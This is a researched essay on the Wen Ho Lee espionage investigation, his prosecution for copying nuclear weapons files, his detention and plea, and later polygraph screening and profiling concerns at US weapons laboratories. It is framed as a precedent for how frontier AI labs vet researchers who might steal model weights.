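# The Wen Ho Lee case as a precedent for vetting scientists at AI labs

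## How the investigation settled on one suspect, 1995 to 1999

Wen Ho Lee, an American engineer born in Taiwan in 1939, wrote computer codes for nuclear weapons at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In 1996 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began to investigate him as the likely source of a leak to China about the W88, then the most modern warhead in the American arsenal. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but in December 1999 they indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets for copying weapons files onto portable tapes. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count and went free with an apology from the judge.

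The Lee case is relevant to the debate over security at frontier AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. A lab's most valuable secrets include its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Many of the researchers who work with such secrets come from abroad, a good number of them from China. The labs face an insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages what the access covers. They have to decide how much vetting to do, which means choosing what checks to make on a person's trustworthiness before or during sensitive work. People who fear a hunt for Chinese spies can cite Lee as a man on whom investigators fixed too early, while people who want stricter checks can reply that he held a clearance, had drawn the FBI's attention more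 than once, and still copied the files without anybody stopping him.

The fullest account of the investigation is a Justice Department review. Attorney General Janet Reno assigned it in May 1999 to a team led by Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor. The team finished a year later, but the main public release came only in December 2001, with one whole chapter blacked out, according to a press report in *December 2001 News* (2001), a bulletin of the Federation of American Scientists.

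### Los Alamos, X Division and the meaning of a clearance

Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons for the Energy Department. Its X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, had the tightest security at the laboratory, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). Lee worked there from 1982 to 1998. He had trained as a mechanical engineer, with a doctorate from Texas A&M University, though newspapers often called him a physicist. His team maintained five "Lagrangian" codes, programs that simulate how materials flow under extreme pressure by tracking each parcel of material. He had been a US citizen since 1974, so when officials later discussed China's interest in recruiting "ethnic Chinese", they were referring to his ancestry rather than his nationality.

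Lee held a "Q" clearance, which the Energy Department requires for access to nuclear weapons secrets. A security clearance is a government finding, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. It does not establish that the person will handle the information properly or that he has seen any particular secret. The finding is also only as reliable as the file it is based on, and Lee's file was incomplete. In the chapter *The 1982-1984 Investigation of Wen Ho Lee*, Bellows's team found that the FBI had never formally told the Energy Department what it learned about Lee during that investigation. A department reviewer found the FBI papers in 1989 and asked headquarters for help. Headquarters lost the file and found it again in May 1993. A month later, a reviewer recommended continuing the clearance.

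The missing information was significant. In December 1982 Lee telephoned a former scientist at Lawrence Livermore, the other main weapons-design laboratory, whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China. A wiretap recorded Lee saying he thought he could find out who had "squealed" on the man. When questioned in November 1983, Lee denied making the call. A month later he explained that he had been sending papers to Taiwanese nuclear researchers and had thought the other scientist was in trouble for the same thing. The papers were unclassified but stamped against foreign dissemination. Lee then helped the FBI by meeting the suspect. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Suspected Spy Faced Inquiry 15 Years Ago* that his first answers on a polygraph in January 1984 indicated deception on seven questions. He passed a retest after explaining himself, and the FBI closed the case.

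*Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Specter, 2000), an interim report by the Republican senator who led the subcommittee's inquiry, lists two trips Lee made to Beijing on laboratory business, in 1986 and 1988, when he visited the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist came to Los Alamos, greeted Lee and reportedly let others know that Lee had helped China's programme. Lee had never reported meeting him, although department rules required it. The FBI opened a second inquiry, this time into whether Lee had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software. None of this proves espionage, and the laboratory had approved the trips, but it was a fair reason to look at him, and Bellows's team thought so too.

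### From a Chinese document to one laboratory

In the summer of 1995 an unsolicited source, or "walk-in", gave American intelligence a 74-page Chinese document dated 1988. It contained details of several American warheads, mostly in a two-page chart. The most worrying entries concerned the W88, which arms the Trident II submarine missile. The Central Intelligence Agency later determined that Chinese intelligence services had directed the walk-in, but analysts who reviewed the document still concluded that it held real American design information.

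The Energy Department had already convened a panel of weapons experts to study China's rapid progress in warhead design. The panel found that China had obtained a limited amount of classified data, but the department then told the FBI that China had acquired the W88's design information. In the chapter on *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, Bellows's team treated this exaggeration as the root cause of the investigation's problems. Investigators who think a whole design has leaked will naturally look at the laboratory that made it, but if only a few facts have leaked, they have to consider everyone who received them. A warhead's data travel widely among the engineers, assembly plants and military offices that turn a design into a weapon. Thompson and Lieberman (1999), in *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling of the Espionage*, a joint statement by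 the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a Senate committee, cited a presidential advisory board's finding that key W88 data had been available at numerous government and military bodies since at least 1983. The department still placed the loss between 1984 and 1988, and most probably at Los Alamos.

The department looked for suspects through an Administrative Inquiry, a preliminary step before it handed the case to the FBI. The inquiry began on 25 September 1995, according to Bellows (the two senators give 28 September), and ended on 28 May 1996. The department had one investigator on it, and an FBI agent joined him for a few weeks. Bellows's team could find no good reason why the FBI, whose job included finding spies, had not taken over at the start.

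The two men interviewed almost nobody who could have corrected them, because they wanted to keep the inquiry discreet. One person they did consult at Los Alamos warned that many people have access to a warhead's development, but no surviving draft mentions this. At Livermore, the investigator asked a scientist for a date. The scientist misunderstood the question and answered "March 1990", and the investigator excluded the entire laboratory because of that answer. Nobody examined Sandia, which engineers warheads into usable weapons, or Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles them, although the original plan had included Pantex.

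The inquiry also led the FBI to set aside a better lead. In November 1995 the FBI suspended its own investigation of Lee's possible help with Chinese codes to wait for the department's result. Lee worked on codes and was copying them. The Senate subcommittee later complained that the FBI never asked how a missing warhead design related to the software help that had first made it suspicious in 1994. Because they fixated on the W88, investigators neglected both other possible sources of the leak and the copying that Lee had actually done.

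### From seventy names to two

The investigators planned to compare three lists of Los Alamos staff: those with access to the W88 information, those who had travelled to China in the relevant years, and those who had dealt with visiting Chinese delegations. The laboratory's records were too poor to produce the third list. Travel records yielded seventy names, and a check for access cut these to a much shorter list. The investigators partly guessed at who had access, assuming that anyone with a Q clearance and a job in the right division had seen W88 secrets. One person they named as a suspect turned out never to have accepted a Q clearance.

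Lee's name did not come from this comparison. It was already listed, among others, in a handwritten note from June 1995, more than three months before the inquiry opened. A month after the note, a contact at Livermore linked him to an earlier FBI investigation. Bellows's team judged that from then on he was always going to be at or near the top of the list. The inquiry should have left a number of suspects, but it narrowed to one.

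Editing did the rest. Five versions of the inquiry's report survive, and the changes between them are the best evidence of how a list became a case against one couple:

- In early March 1996 the FBI agent wrote a plan for the full investigation that he expected to follow. It called for work at Livermore, Sandia, Pantex, the Rocky Flats plant, and the Energy Department's headquarters and Albuquerque office, to learn who had held W88 information and when.
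- A draft of 22 March named three suspects: Lee, his wife Sylvia, a support worker at Los Alamos who had often hosted Chinese delegations, and a third person. It also warned that the team still had to review records at several other places.
- On 5 April the department's investigator wrote that it would be premature to conclude that the Lees were responsible. By 2 May, after the misunderstanding at Livermore, he was calling Lee the "most logical suspect".
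- His signed report ran to 89 pages, bore the mark "pending", and kept the warning about other locations.
- The version that the department's intelligence office sent to the FBI on 28 May ran to 41 pages, had no signature and bore the mark "closed". Its editors had removed the agent's plan and the warning, and had dropped the third suspect without any new evidence. In their place stood a sentence calling the Lees the most logical suspects.

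The FBI agent's name was on the cover. He had moved to another assignment and never saw the final text.

Two days after receiving the report, the FBI opened a full investigation of only Wen Ho and Sylvia Lee. No agent debriefed the colleague who had worked on the inquiry or asked to see the expert panel's written conclusions. In December 1997, headquarters told the Albuquerque office to open preliminary inquiries into other people mentioned in the report, but the office ignored the instruction until 1999. When Will Lueckenhoff, a new senior agent in Albuquerque, finally read the report critically, he called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be three hundred suspects.

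### A refused warrant and two polygraphs

FBI agents in Albuquerque wanted to see Lee's computer in November 1996. A counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos told them that Lee had signed nothing that allowed monitoring, but he had signed a waiver allowing it in April 1995. FBI lawyers therefore decided that a search would need an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Act lets a special court authorise surveillance of an American if there is probable cause to believe that he is an agent of a foreign power.

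The FBI sent its request to the Justice Department's intelligence office in June 1997, and the office turned it down on 12 August. The lawyers objected that some of the evidence was old. Allan Kornblum, who handled the case, objected more fundamentally that investigators had started with several suspects and investigated only two. Others on the list had also had access and gone to China, and some were also ethnic Chinese. Without investigating them, nobody could tell whether the Lees stood out. Bellows's team described this flaw at length three years later.

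Yet the same team concluded that the lawyers were wrong to refuse the application. In its opening chapter, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, the Attorney General's Review Team found that the application as written showed probable cause. It also found that the application repeated the Energy Department's misstatements about the leak, so nobody who knew the truth could have put it before a court. These findings are consistent because the lawyers did not know that the request rested on a false premise. Specter and his subcommittee went further, arguing that approval could have exposed Lee's copying in 1997. That is possible but far from certain because, as Thompson and Lieberman recorded, the FBI had not asked to search his computer.

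On the day of the refusal, FBI director Louis Freeh told the Energy Department that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave Lee's access in place. The department let him keep it for sixteen more months, including access to a vault of some 50,000 classified documents. In August 1998 an FBI agent posing as a Chinese intelligence officer contacted Lee. Lee did not promptly report the approach, and when security staff asked about it, he left out the hotel name and beeper number the agent had given him.

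By December a House committee under the Republican Christopher Cox was about to report on Chinese espionage, and senior Energy Department officials wanted the case finished. On 23 December they had a contractor, Wackenhut, give Lee a polygraph. Before the test, Lee disclosed a 1988 meeting in a Beijing hotel room. According to two books, one of them Lee's own, a Chinese weapons scientist had asked him there about the W88's detonation system, and Lee said he had told the scientist he did not know the answer. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) cites both books.

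The examiners then asked whether he had committed espionage, given classified weapons data to any unauthorised person, had contact with anyone to commit espionage, or had personal contact with anyone he knew had committed it. He answered no each time, and they judged him truthful. Bellows's team describes what happened next in its chapter on *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee*. The department suspended Lee's access anyway and gave the FBI thirty days to resolve the case. On 22 January 1999 the Albuquerque office wrote to headquarters that Lee did not appear to be the source of the W88 leak. Meanwhile the department's polygraph manager had re-read the charts and could not reproduce the favourable result. On 2 February the FBI's polygraph unit decided that Lee had not passed. That same day Ed Curran, the department's counterintelligence chief, had arranged for Lee to return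 to X Division, and only a late telephone call from the FBI prevented it.

*Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph*, Attkisson's report for CBS News, said that whether Lee had passed the December polygraph depended on who read the charts. The National Research Council thought it impossible to judge the competing accounts without the original readings. On 10 February the FBI ran its own test, with questions about specific codes and the W88, and its examiner scored two answers as deceptive and two as inconclusive. The result justified more questions, but it was weak evidence that Lee had given away W88 information, since an FBI office had just concluded from the December test that he had not.

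### The newspapers, the dismissal and the Cox report

On 6 March 1999 (the Senate subcommittee's report gives 5 March) the New York Times published "Breach at Los Alamos", by James Risen and Jeff Gerth. Quoting unnamed officials, they wrote that China had used secrets stolen from an American laboratory to miniaturise its bombs, and that some officials accused the White House of playing the matter down. The article did not name Lee, who had agreed the day before to a search of his office that led agents to the copied files. On 7 March FBI agents interrogated him again, told him that his children would have to live with the shame, and reminded him that the government had electrocuted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Lee did not confess. Bellows's team praised the interview of 5 March but condemned this one. On 8 March Lee lost his job and the press learned his name. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson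 called the timing a coincidence.

In an editors' note on 26 September 2000, after Lee's release, the Times defended its coverage overall but regretted not doing more to give him the benefit of the doubt. The editors conceded that some of the writing had adopted the alarmed tone of the officials it relied on as sources.

The Cox Committee published its unclassified report on 25 May 1999. It said that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, and it referred to Lee's case without naming him. A month earlier, the intelligence agencies had given a more measured assessment that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons. Both documents support the view that China had obtained secrets, but neither shows who supplied them. The FBI widened its search in 1999, and the Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that by October 2000 investigators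 had reportedly turned to the Pentagon and its contractors.

### Did ancestry make Lee the suspect?

Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, told reporters in 1999 that investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. In the summer of 2000, Lee's lawyers filed sworn statements from Vrooman and from Charles Washington, a former acting counterintelligence chief at the Energy Department. Both said that Lee's ethnicity had improperly influenced the choice. Their inside knowledge of the case gives their statements some weight, but Vrooman also had a personal stake, since the department had recommended disciplining him over the affair.

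Bellows's team had delivered its report in May, so it was answering allegations made in the press. It found many faults in the inquiry but wrote, "Racism was not among them." Its evidence was mostly about procedure. The investigators had reviewed every file that met their criteria and had never assembled a set of Chinese American files. Of the twenty Livermore employees on their lists, nine were born in the United States and others in Germany, Japan and Canada. The team argued that Lee kept coming up because of his link to an earlier suspect and because the FBI already had an inquiry open on him. The Senate subcommittee also called the profiling charge unfounded.

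The department's investigative plan of June 1995 proposed to start by identifying US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design, on the ground that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese. Bellows's team gave the plan little weight because nobody had carried it out and because experienced counterintelligence agents held the same belief about China. But Specter lists the belief among the points behind the surveillance request of 1997, which included that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese abroad and encourages them to visit the homeland, and that the Lees had taken holidays in China after their official trips. Those holidays became part of the argument for probable cause, though they might have meant little in another traveller's file.

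Bellows's findings are good evidence against the charge that investigators searched only among Chinese Americans, but much weaker evidence that ancestry made no difference once Lee was under consideration, because the FBI had not investigated the people it could have compared him with.

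## Arrest, solitary confinement and the plea, 1999 to 2006

The search of Lee's office on 5 March 1999 shifted the case from a leak about the W88 to his handling of computer files. Agents found a list of files, and a Los Alamos physicist who read it recognised descriptions of weapons codes and saw that Lee had stored the files on the part of the laboratory's network meant for unclassified work. By September, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight, the government had separated the two matters and begun a new W88 inquiry, without telling the public that Lee was apparently no longer a suspect in it. The charges against Lee in December all concerned the files.

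### The files and the tapes

The Los Alamos network had several partitions, including a secure "red" one restricted to people with a Q clearance and an open "green" one that staff without any clearance could use. Scientists often had good reason to move a file from red to green, and the system relied on them to confirm that the file held nothing classified. In 1993 and 1994 Lee gathered classified files into 19 archives and moved them to green. According to *Statement for the Record*, Reno and Freeh's (2000) joint testimony to two Senate committees, he typed a command that set the classification level to "unclassified", then used a machine reserved for such transfers.

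Lee had no tape drive of his own in X Division, so he copied the archives onto portable cartridges at a colleague's computer in T Division, outside the secure area. The copying took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days. By 1997 the laboratory allowed staff to attach tape drives to the secure network, and that year he made one more tape directly from it.

The tapes held source codes that simulate a nuclear explosion, "input decks" giving the dimensions and materials of particular weapons, and data on how those materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. Lee copied more than 800 megabytes, or about 400,000 pages. The grand jury's *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico lists ten tapes with classified contents, seven of them missing. Shortly before his plea in September 2000, Lee disclosed that he had also made copies of the tapes, so fourteen or more could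 be missing. He swore that he had destroyed them all and shown them to nobody.

Lee's behaviour under suspicion looked bad. After officials barred him from X Division on 23 December 1998, he tried to get in five times that evening and again at 3:30 the next morning. Over three weeks in January and February 1999 he deleted more than 360 files from the open network, and he called the computer help desk because the files were "not going away".

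Nobody has established why he made the tapes. Prosecutors at first implied that he meant to help a foreign power, then in July 2000 suggested that he might have wanted to improve his chances of getting a job abroad. Lee wrote in his 2002 memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, that he had wanted backups after losing files during a change of computer systems. Reno and Freeh had told the Senate in 2000 that his colleagues knew of no work-related reason for the tapes, and that he had little to do with much of what was on them.

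Neither spying nor making backups fully explains the evidence. Lee gave the files obvious names and left them on the open network for years while an automatic monitoring system was running, which would be strange conduct for a spy. But agents also found three classified documents in his office from which someone had removed the classification marks, in one case by cutting them off the pages, and making backups would not require that. Reno was asked the day after the plea whether she had any idea of his motive, and she said she did not.

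### Fifty-nine counts

FBI agents arrested Lee on 10 December 1999, the day he was indicted under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act. The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data", broadly all information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons that the Energy Department has not released. The Espionage Act applies to people who keep defence secrets without permission, even if they do not spy.

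| Counts | Law | Conduct alleged | State of mind alleged | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. § 2276 | Altering or concealing 19 files and removing 10 tapes | Intent to injure the United States and to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life |
| 30–39 | Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. § 2275 | Acquiring the data on 10 tapes | The same | Life |
| 40–49 | Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 793(c) | Obtaining defence information on 10 tapes | Purpose of obtaining it, with reason to believe he would unlawfully keep it | 10 years |
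| 50–59 | Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 793(e) | Keeping the 10 tapes without authority | Wilfulness | 10 years |

None of the counts accused Lee of passing anything to China or anyone else. John Kelly, the US Attorney in New Mexico, had ruled out the most serious espionage charge in June 1999. In May, he had warned Washington that he would have difficulty proving intent to harm the United States, and that nobody had prosecuted this kind of Atomic Energy Act violation before. *Politics Colors Pursuit of Wen Ho Lee*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, asked how the government could prove that intent while admitting it had no evidence of a transfer.

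The prosecutors inferred intent from Lee's conduct. They argued that he had worked secretly, lied to colleagues and destroyed evidence, and that by copying the files he had deprived the country of exclusive control over its secrets. The last argument is weak, because anybody who deliberately takes secrets home ends the government's exclusive control of them. On this reasoning, almost every offence punishable by ten years in prison would become punishable by life. Reno approved the Atomic Energy Act charges herself, as the law required, and maintained afterwards that the government could have proved all 59 counts.

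### How secret were the files?

At the first bail hearing, on 13 December, Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos, testified that in the wrong hands the codes and data could "change the global strategic balance". The government called the material the "crown jewels" of the American weapons programme.

Lee's lawyers replied that the files were marked PARD, for "Protect as Restricted Data", when he copied them. Laboratories used this marking for large volumes of unsorted computer output that might contain a little classified material. The Congressional Research Service therefore called the information "not classified at the time". The indictment described the files as Secret or Confidential Restricted Data, both below Top Secret. A government witness conceded in August 2000 that staff could send Secret material by registered mail if they wrapped it twice.

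Reno and Freeh insisted that the classification had never changed. They had a good legal case, because Restricted Data is defined by its subject, and a weapons code is still Restricted Data if nobody has marked it. The marking matters more to the question of intent, because someone who copies files marked PARD has been told to protect them but has not been told that they contain the most valuable weapons secrets.

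Experts also disagreed about the danger. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the tapes would be of very limited use to China or any other nuclear power, because those countries had their own codes and would prefer them. Walter Goad, another Los Alamos veteran, called the crown-jewels label an "unbridled exaggeration". John Richter, who had designed weapons there for decades, testified that 99 per cent of the material was unclassified. But Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, said Lee had arranged each code with the subroutines it needed, so a recipient could run it without much instruction. He feared the tapes could help another country build warheads small enough to defeat missile defences.

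The defence experts had not examined the tapes, and Richter later told the Senate subcommittee that his 99 per cent figure applied only to the codes. He still thought the loss "marginally harmful, at worst". A technical expert helping the FBI had given a more moderate opinion in April 1999, saying that the files would not be enough to build or copy an American weapon but could save a foreign programme years of research. That opinion seems closer to the truth than either side's claims. It would justify a serious prosecution, but it does not fit well with the claim that Lee could endanger the country with a few words from jail.

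### Nine months in Santa Fe

Prosecutors used that claim to argue for keeping him in jail. Federal law favours release before trial, and a judge may refuse it on grounds of danger only if there is clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep the public safe. Prosecutors argued that Lee might tell someone where the missing tapes were or help whoever already had them, and that even a phrase like "Uncle Wen says hello" might be a signal. Kelly warned that foreign agents could kidnap him, and the lead FBI agent, Robert Messemer, predicted a surge of hostile intelligence activity around the tapes. These arguments persuaded District Judge James Parker, who ordered on 30 December that Lee stay in custody. In the same ruling, he urged the government to find ways to ease the conditions of Lee's detention.

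The Santa Fe County jail kept Lee alone in a cell under constant supervision. His wife and children could see him for one hour a week, without physical contact and with an FBI agent listening. They had to speak English until the FBI supplied an agent who understood Mandarin. He could telephone only his lawyers. Whenever he left the cell, guards put him in handcuffs, a waist chain and leg irons, and until July 2000 he wore restraints even to exercise. He wore ankle chains while he worked with his lawyers in a secure room at the courthouse. One of those lawyers, Nancy Hollander, who had defended murderers and drug dealers, said in The Nation's *No Defense* that she had "never had a client treated like Wen Ho Lee".

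Officials answered that the jail applied the same restraints to every prisoner in segregation, and that on more than 90 days Lee spent part of the day outside the jail with his lawyers. A local sheriff who visited in March 2000 reported that Lee praised the staff and asked only for more fruit at dinner. Some of the complaints, including one about a light left on in his cell, surfaced only after the plea. But the special restrictions on his communications needed the Attorney General's authorisation, which Reno did not sign until 13 January 2000. The subcommittee concluded that any such restrictions during the first month lacked proper authority.

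### August 2000

Lee's lawyers asked again for bail in July, and Parker heard evidence from 16 to 18 August. Messemer had testified in December that Lee deceived the T Division colleague by saying he wanted to use the colleague's computer to download a résumé. Parker had relied on this testimony when he called Lee's conduct deeply troubling. Messemer now admitted that Lee had spoken of downloading files. "My testimony was incorrect," he said, according to *FBI Agent Recants Testimony* (2000), an Associated Press report carried by News On 6. He also conceded that he had no evidence that Lee had posted his letters asking about jobs abroad, though Reno and Freeh later maintained that such evidence existed. The surge in hostile intelligence activity that Messemer had predicted had not occurred.

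On 24 August Parker granted bail. The draft conditions in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Order* (2000) required Lee to post a $1 million bond and stay at home with electronic monitoring. His neighbours would act as custodians, and agents could listen to his calls, open his post and search his wife whenever she left or returned home.

Parker gave his reasons a week later in a *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000). He wrote that the picture, pitch black in December, was now a "mottled shade of gray". He found the government's most startling example of deception by Lee groundless, but other examples still worried him, such as Lee's ten-year silence about the hotel-room meeting in Beijing. He acknowledged that another judge could have decided differently. The government appealed, and the federal appeals court stayed the order,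 so Lee remained in jail.

Prosecutors had another problem with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets the government replace secret evidence at trial with unclassified summaries if the judge finds them adequate. One of Lee's lawyers had promised a "long, slow death march" under the Act. On 1 August Parker ruled that several secret matters, including alleged flaws in the codes, were relevant to the defence. The government could still have appealed, but it now faced the prospect of having to either discuss weapons codes in open court or drop the case.

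The second was the claim of selective prosecution. Lee's lawyers sought documents to show that the government had singled him out because he was ethnically Chinese. Their exhibits included the affidavit that the FBI had used in April 1999 to get a warrant to search his home. In it, an agent swore to the FBI's belief that China's intelligence operations "virtually always target overseas ethnic Chinese". The subcommittee defended the affidavit by arguing that it described whom China tries to recruit and did not claim that those people are more likely to agree. The distinction is real, but the agent made the statement to help persuade a judge that Lee's house probably contained evidence of a crime, and it could do that only if his ancestry counted as evidence.

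Parker ordered the government to give him a large body of material for private review by 15 September, including counterintelligence training tapes and a classified State Department report (Benke 2000, *Judge Orders Government to Produce Evidence of Ethnic Profiling*, Associated Press). The parties settled two days before the deadline. Reno and Freeh later gave the Senate several reasons for the plea, including the ruling on secret evidence, the bail decision and the damage to Messemer's credibility, but they did not list the order on profiling. The timing suggests that the order may have contributed to the plea. Because the plea ended the government's duty to produce the documents, nobody outside the government can say what they would have shown.

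### The hearing of 13 September

The plea covered Count 57, which concerned a single cartridge, Tape L. In *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Lee, 2000), he admitted that he used an unsecured computer to download one file onto the tape, knew he could not lawfully have it outside X Division, and kept it. The other terms are in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). Lee was sentenced to the 278 days he had already served, with no fine and no supervision afterwards. In return, he agreed to ten days of questioning under oath, a polygraph if the government wanted one, and a year of further cooperation. If he lied about the tapes, the agreement would be void. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts.

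Parker asked George Stamboulidis, the lead prosecutor, why a man the government had called an extreme danger could now go home without restrictions. Stamboulidis answered that Lee had for the first time given sworn assurances about the tapes and would face far worse trouble if those assurances proved false. Parker asked whether a statement under oath was enough, given how often prosecutors had called Lee a liar.

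The judge then told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, that he would have faced some risk of conviction at a trial, and that 278 days for the offence was "not unjust". But he condemned the jailing of a man still presumed innocent, under "demeaning, unnecessarily punitive conditions". He said the executive branch had misled him in December, and he apologised for the unfair way it had held Lee in custody. The apology was for the detention, and people who cite it as a finding of innocence have misread it.

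Parker blamed the "top decision makers" at the Justice and Energy Departments and those who had run the local prosecution in December, and said they had embarrassed the whole nation. He praised the courtroom lawyers on both sides. He also asked why prosecutors had brought so many charges carrying life sentences only to abandon them, and said the plea would keep the answer hidden. Mark Holscher, Lee's lead lawyer, had already explained that the charges affected Lee's choices because he might serve up to eight years even if he won on 58 counts and lost on one.

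### The official replies and the Senate report

President Clinton said the next day that the affair was "quite troubling" and that he found the government's two positions hard to reconcile. Reno declined to apologise. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Janet Reno's Weekly News Briefing* (2000), she said that Lee could have explained himself from the start and "must look to himself". She regretted that Parker felt misled but was not embarrassed. Before the Senate on 26 September, she and Freeh said that they had accepted the plea above all to learn what had happened to the tapes. They argued that convicting Lee on every count would not have made him talk.

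Accounts differ on whether the government could have had the same bargain nine months earlier. In a letter on the morning of the indictment, Holscher had offered to have Lee take a polygraph about the tapes. Reno said that the defence never followed through, and Stamboulidis told Parker that Holscher had withdrawn the offer. Holscher also maintained in the letter that Lee had never mishandled the tapes, which Lee's plea later contradicted. The December 1999 offer was therefore worth less to the government than the September 2000 agreement, though the subcommittee thought the difference marginal as far as the tapes were concerned.

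In its final report, published in December 2001, the subcommittee accepted that the files were highly sensitive and that a plea was the right outcome, but it criticised officials for being careless for years and then harsh. The laboratory's monitoring system had flagged Lee's activity in 1993 and again in 1997, while he was under investigation, yet the FBI did not learn of this until April 1999. Lee told investigators that the tapes were still in his office on 23 December 1998, the day of the polygraph that he was said to have passed. Although the FBI never sought to monitor his communications electronically between March and December 1999, prosecutors then told a court that any message he sent might be catastrophic.

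The senators found no convincing reason for holding him so strictly and asked whether officials had meant to force a confession. The contrast with the preceding months supports that suspicion but does not prove it. The subcommittee still described the tapes as missing.

In December 1999, days after his arrest, Lee sued the Energy Department, the Justice Department and the FBI, accusing them of violating the Privacy Act by leaking personal information about him to the press. To prove it, he needed to know who had talked to reporters. Several journalists refused to name their sources, and judges held them in contempt. Lee settled the case in June 2006 for $1,645,000. The government paid $895,000 towards his legal fees and related taxes. Five news organisations that he had not sued, ABC News, the Associated Press, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post, paid the other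 $750,000 and kept their sources confidential.

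## What later screening and prosecutions showed, 2000 to 2026

The affair changed the weapons laboratories before Lee's case had ended. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress voted in September 1999 to create the National Nuclear Security Administration within the Energy Department, after a presidential advisory board had called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". The department also began testing its staff for signs of espionage more widely than ever before, while assuring Asian American employees that it was not singling them out.

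### The weapons laboratories after Lee

Before 1999, the Department of Energy used the polygraph only to investigate specific incidents. In March 1999 it began screening about 800 people in high-risk programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Congress raised the number to 13,000 that autumn. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December that 800 tests would be enough, but Congress widened the programme again in 2000, and the department eventually estimated that it would have to test more than 20,000 people.

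Richardson had set up a Task Force Against Racial Profiling, which reported in January 2000, a month after Lee's arrest. According to the Department of Energy's *Richardson Releases Task Force Against Racial Profiling Report* (2000), Asian Pacific American employees told the task force during its visits that they felt colleagues doubted their loyalty, and thought this was hurting their chances of promotion and good assignments. Some believed that counterintelligence officers were targeting staff of Chinese ethnicity. Employees were also unsure whether the new security rules treated naturalised citizens differently from foreigners. Richardson appointed an ombudsman, Jeremy Wu, and in October he ordered that the laboratories' contracts include a ban on racial profiling, as Government Executive's *DOE launches plan to combat racial profiling* (2000) reported.

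The department's inspector general then looked for evidence of unfair treatment and found none. But *Special Review of Profiling Concerns at the Department of Energy* (Friedman, 2001) examined only four cases. Wu would not identify the employees who had complained to him in confidence, and the review did not cover Lee's case or the general climate at the laboratories. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told the New York Times that these limits undercut the conclusion (Glanz, 2001, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*).

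Friedman's memorandum was more useful on missing data. In 1994 congressional auditors had found that three department offices suspended the clearances of some racial and ethnic groups more often than chance would predict. They asked the department to find out why and to keep track. Seven years later Friedman could confirm only one year's list of names, and found no sign that anyone had analysed it. Security officials told him that recording national origin systematically might itself look like profiling. The worry is understandable, but without such records the department could not detect bias or show that it had none.

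The evidence on recruitment is also thin. In early 2000 two Asian American academic organisations urged scientists not to apply to the weapons laboratories. Richard Mah, a senior manager at Los Alamos, said the boycott had greatly affected the laboratory's ability to hire Asian Americans, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that embarrassed his employer. By 2002 the laboratories were offering to change their hiring and promotion practices if the boycott ended. But when the GAO, Congress's auditor, studied the laboratories that year, the data were too poor to show whether minority applicants were as likely as white men to be hired.

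### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The Department of Energy had asked the National Research Council to review the science behind the polygraph, and the council's 2003 study undermined the case for mass screening. Its committee drew on 57 studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as mock crimes, and concluded that the tests could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because the examiner has no incident to ask about and must use general questions, which honest people may interpret differently.

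The National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The base rate, or share of spies among the people screened, is therefore one in a thousand. The committee assumed a more accurate test than the research supports, one that would rate a randomly chosen spy as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. Examiners still have to choose how suspicious a chart must look before they fail someone.

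| Threshold | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies who pass | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 20 |

At the strict threshold, an employee who fails has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. At the lenient threshold, the chance is about 5 per cent. At that threshold the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of the workforce correctly, mainly because it passes nearly everybody, but it also passes eight of the ten spies.

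The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites studies that put the polygraph's accuracy at between 80 and 98 per cent. Even 98 per cent is too low for mass screening. A test that caught 98 per cent of spies and cleared 98 per cent of innocent people would still flag about 200 innocent people in this workforce of 10,000. This problem arises because spies are rare, so it affects any screening method, including background checks and software that looks for suspicious behaviour.

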